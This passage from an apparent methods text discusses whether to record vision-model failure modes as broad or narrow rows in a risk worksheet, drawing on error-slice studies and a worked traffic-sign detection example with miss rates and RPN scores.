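Dividing failure modes finely can separate errors that share a remedy. Chen and colleagues tested whether their error slices were distinct bugs by retraining their bear classifier on 20 new images from one slice, white teddy bears in a sitting position. Accuracy on that slice rose from 50% to 87.5%. It also rose from 84% to 86.2% on slices that shared one of the two attributes, such as other white teddy bears. They concluded that error slices defined by different attributes are "not distinct bugs". On slices with neither attribute, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 79.1%, a loss that a team checking only the retrained slice would have missed.

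This was one experiment with little data, and the gain on the overlapping slices might not recur. But the result fits the other arguments for a broad row. A broad row gives the team more data for estimating its rate, keeps the team from losing a risk by dividing it, and doesn't depend on one analyst's reading of a group of photographs. It also keeps the worksheet short enough for people to check.

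### The case for many narrow rows

A model's overall error rate can be far from its error rate on almost all of the data. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) reports error rates from 19% to 92% for five groups of images and 1.5% for the remaining 187,152 images. The five groups made up less than 8% of the data but accounted for about three-quarters of the errors. The overall rate was about 5.6%, well below the rate for any of the five groups and well above the rate for the remaining images. Each group had at least 1,873 images, so sampling error is no reason to merge them.

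Developers can also use narrow groups to decide where to collect data. Chen and colleagues gave three models extra training images, chosen either from the worst error slices or at random. For one object detector, the score rose from 0.651 to 0.683 with images from the worst slices, but only to 0.655 with random ones. Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector with more weight on bicycles partly hidden by a person. Its average precision for all bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining on bicycle images. The same method may work for hidden stop signs, though nobody in these studies tested it.

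Sometimes a broad group contains failures with two different causes. In the bird photographs, researchers usually describe the weakness as "land birds in front of water". Konforti and colleagues found that their network classified about 80% of those correctly. In many of the errors, the network judged the land bird to be medium-sized, and 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. In other errors, the network predicted every concept correctly but still chose the wrong class, because the combination was rare in training. Developers would address the first kind of error by correcting the network's judgment of size, and the second by adding images of the rare combination.

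Konforti and colleagues argue that many small, uniform groups are better than a few large ones, since a large group may hide several failure modes. This goes too far as a general principle, because it would favor groups of a single image, which are perfectly uniform. They limit this problem by ranking very small groups lower and by adding groups only until the fit stops improving, which happened at between 5 and 10 groups on a set of digit pairs. They had planted two weaknesses in that set, so the test is little evidence of how many groups a road camera would need.

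### When to split a row

A rule with two conditions can satisfy both cases. The team splits a row only if the parts differ in cause, effect or countermeasure, and only if it has enough data to give each part its own rate. The first condition gives someone a reason to act on the new row. The second removes most groups that arise by chance, provided the team calculates the rate on encounters it did not use to find the group.

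In the example, night rain passes. Its miss rate has an interval of 2.6% to 6.1%, far above the 0.13% to 0.32% for clear daylight. The car can tell from its clock and wipers when the condition applies, so the carmaker can have it slow down at every mapped junction, which would be tiresome on dry days. Hidden signs also pass, with an interval of 9.8% to 15.6%. But the car can't tell when it has failed to see a sign, so the carmaker can't have it slow down only in that condition.

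It is less clear whether the four kinds of hidden sign should be separate failure modes. A road authority can cut back a branch but can't do much about a parked lorry, so the countermeasures differ. But each kind has only about 125 encounters, and with intervals of roughly 7% to 20%, there is no evidence that the failure rates differ. The team can list the four as causes under one row with one score, and split the row later if the rates turn out to differ.

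A rare condition with a worse effect should be exempt from the requirement for data. Suppose 50 of the signs stand at railway crossings, where a miss could put the car in front of a train, and the detector found all 50. Merging them with the other signs would give a miss there a severity of 8 when it should be 10. They should have their own row, with an occurrence score based on the highest miss rate consistent with the data. With no misses in 50, that rate is about 3/50, or 6%, so occurrence is 8 and the RPN is 480. If the team then drives past 1,500 such signs without a miss, the rate falls to 0.2%, occurrence to 4 and the RPN to 240.
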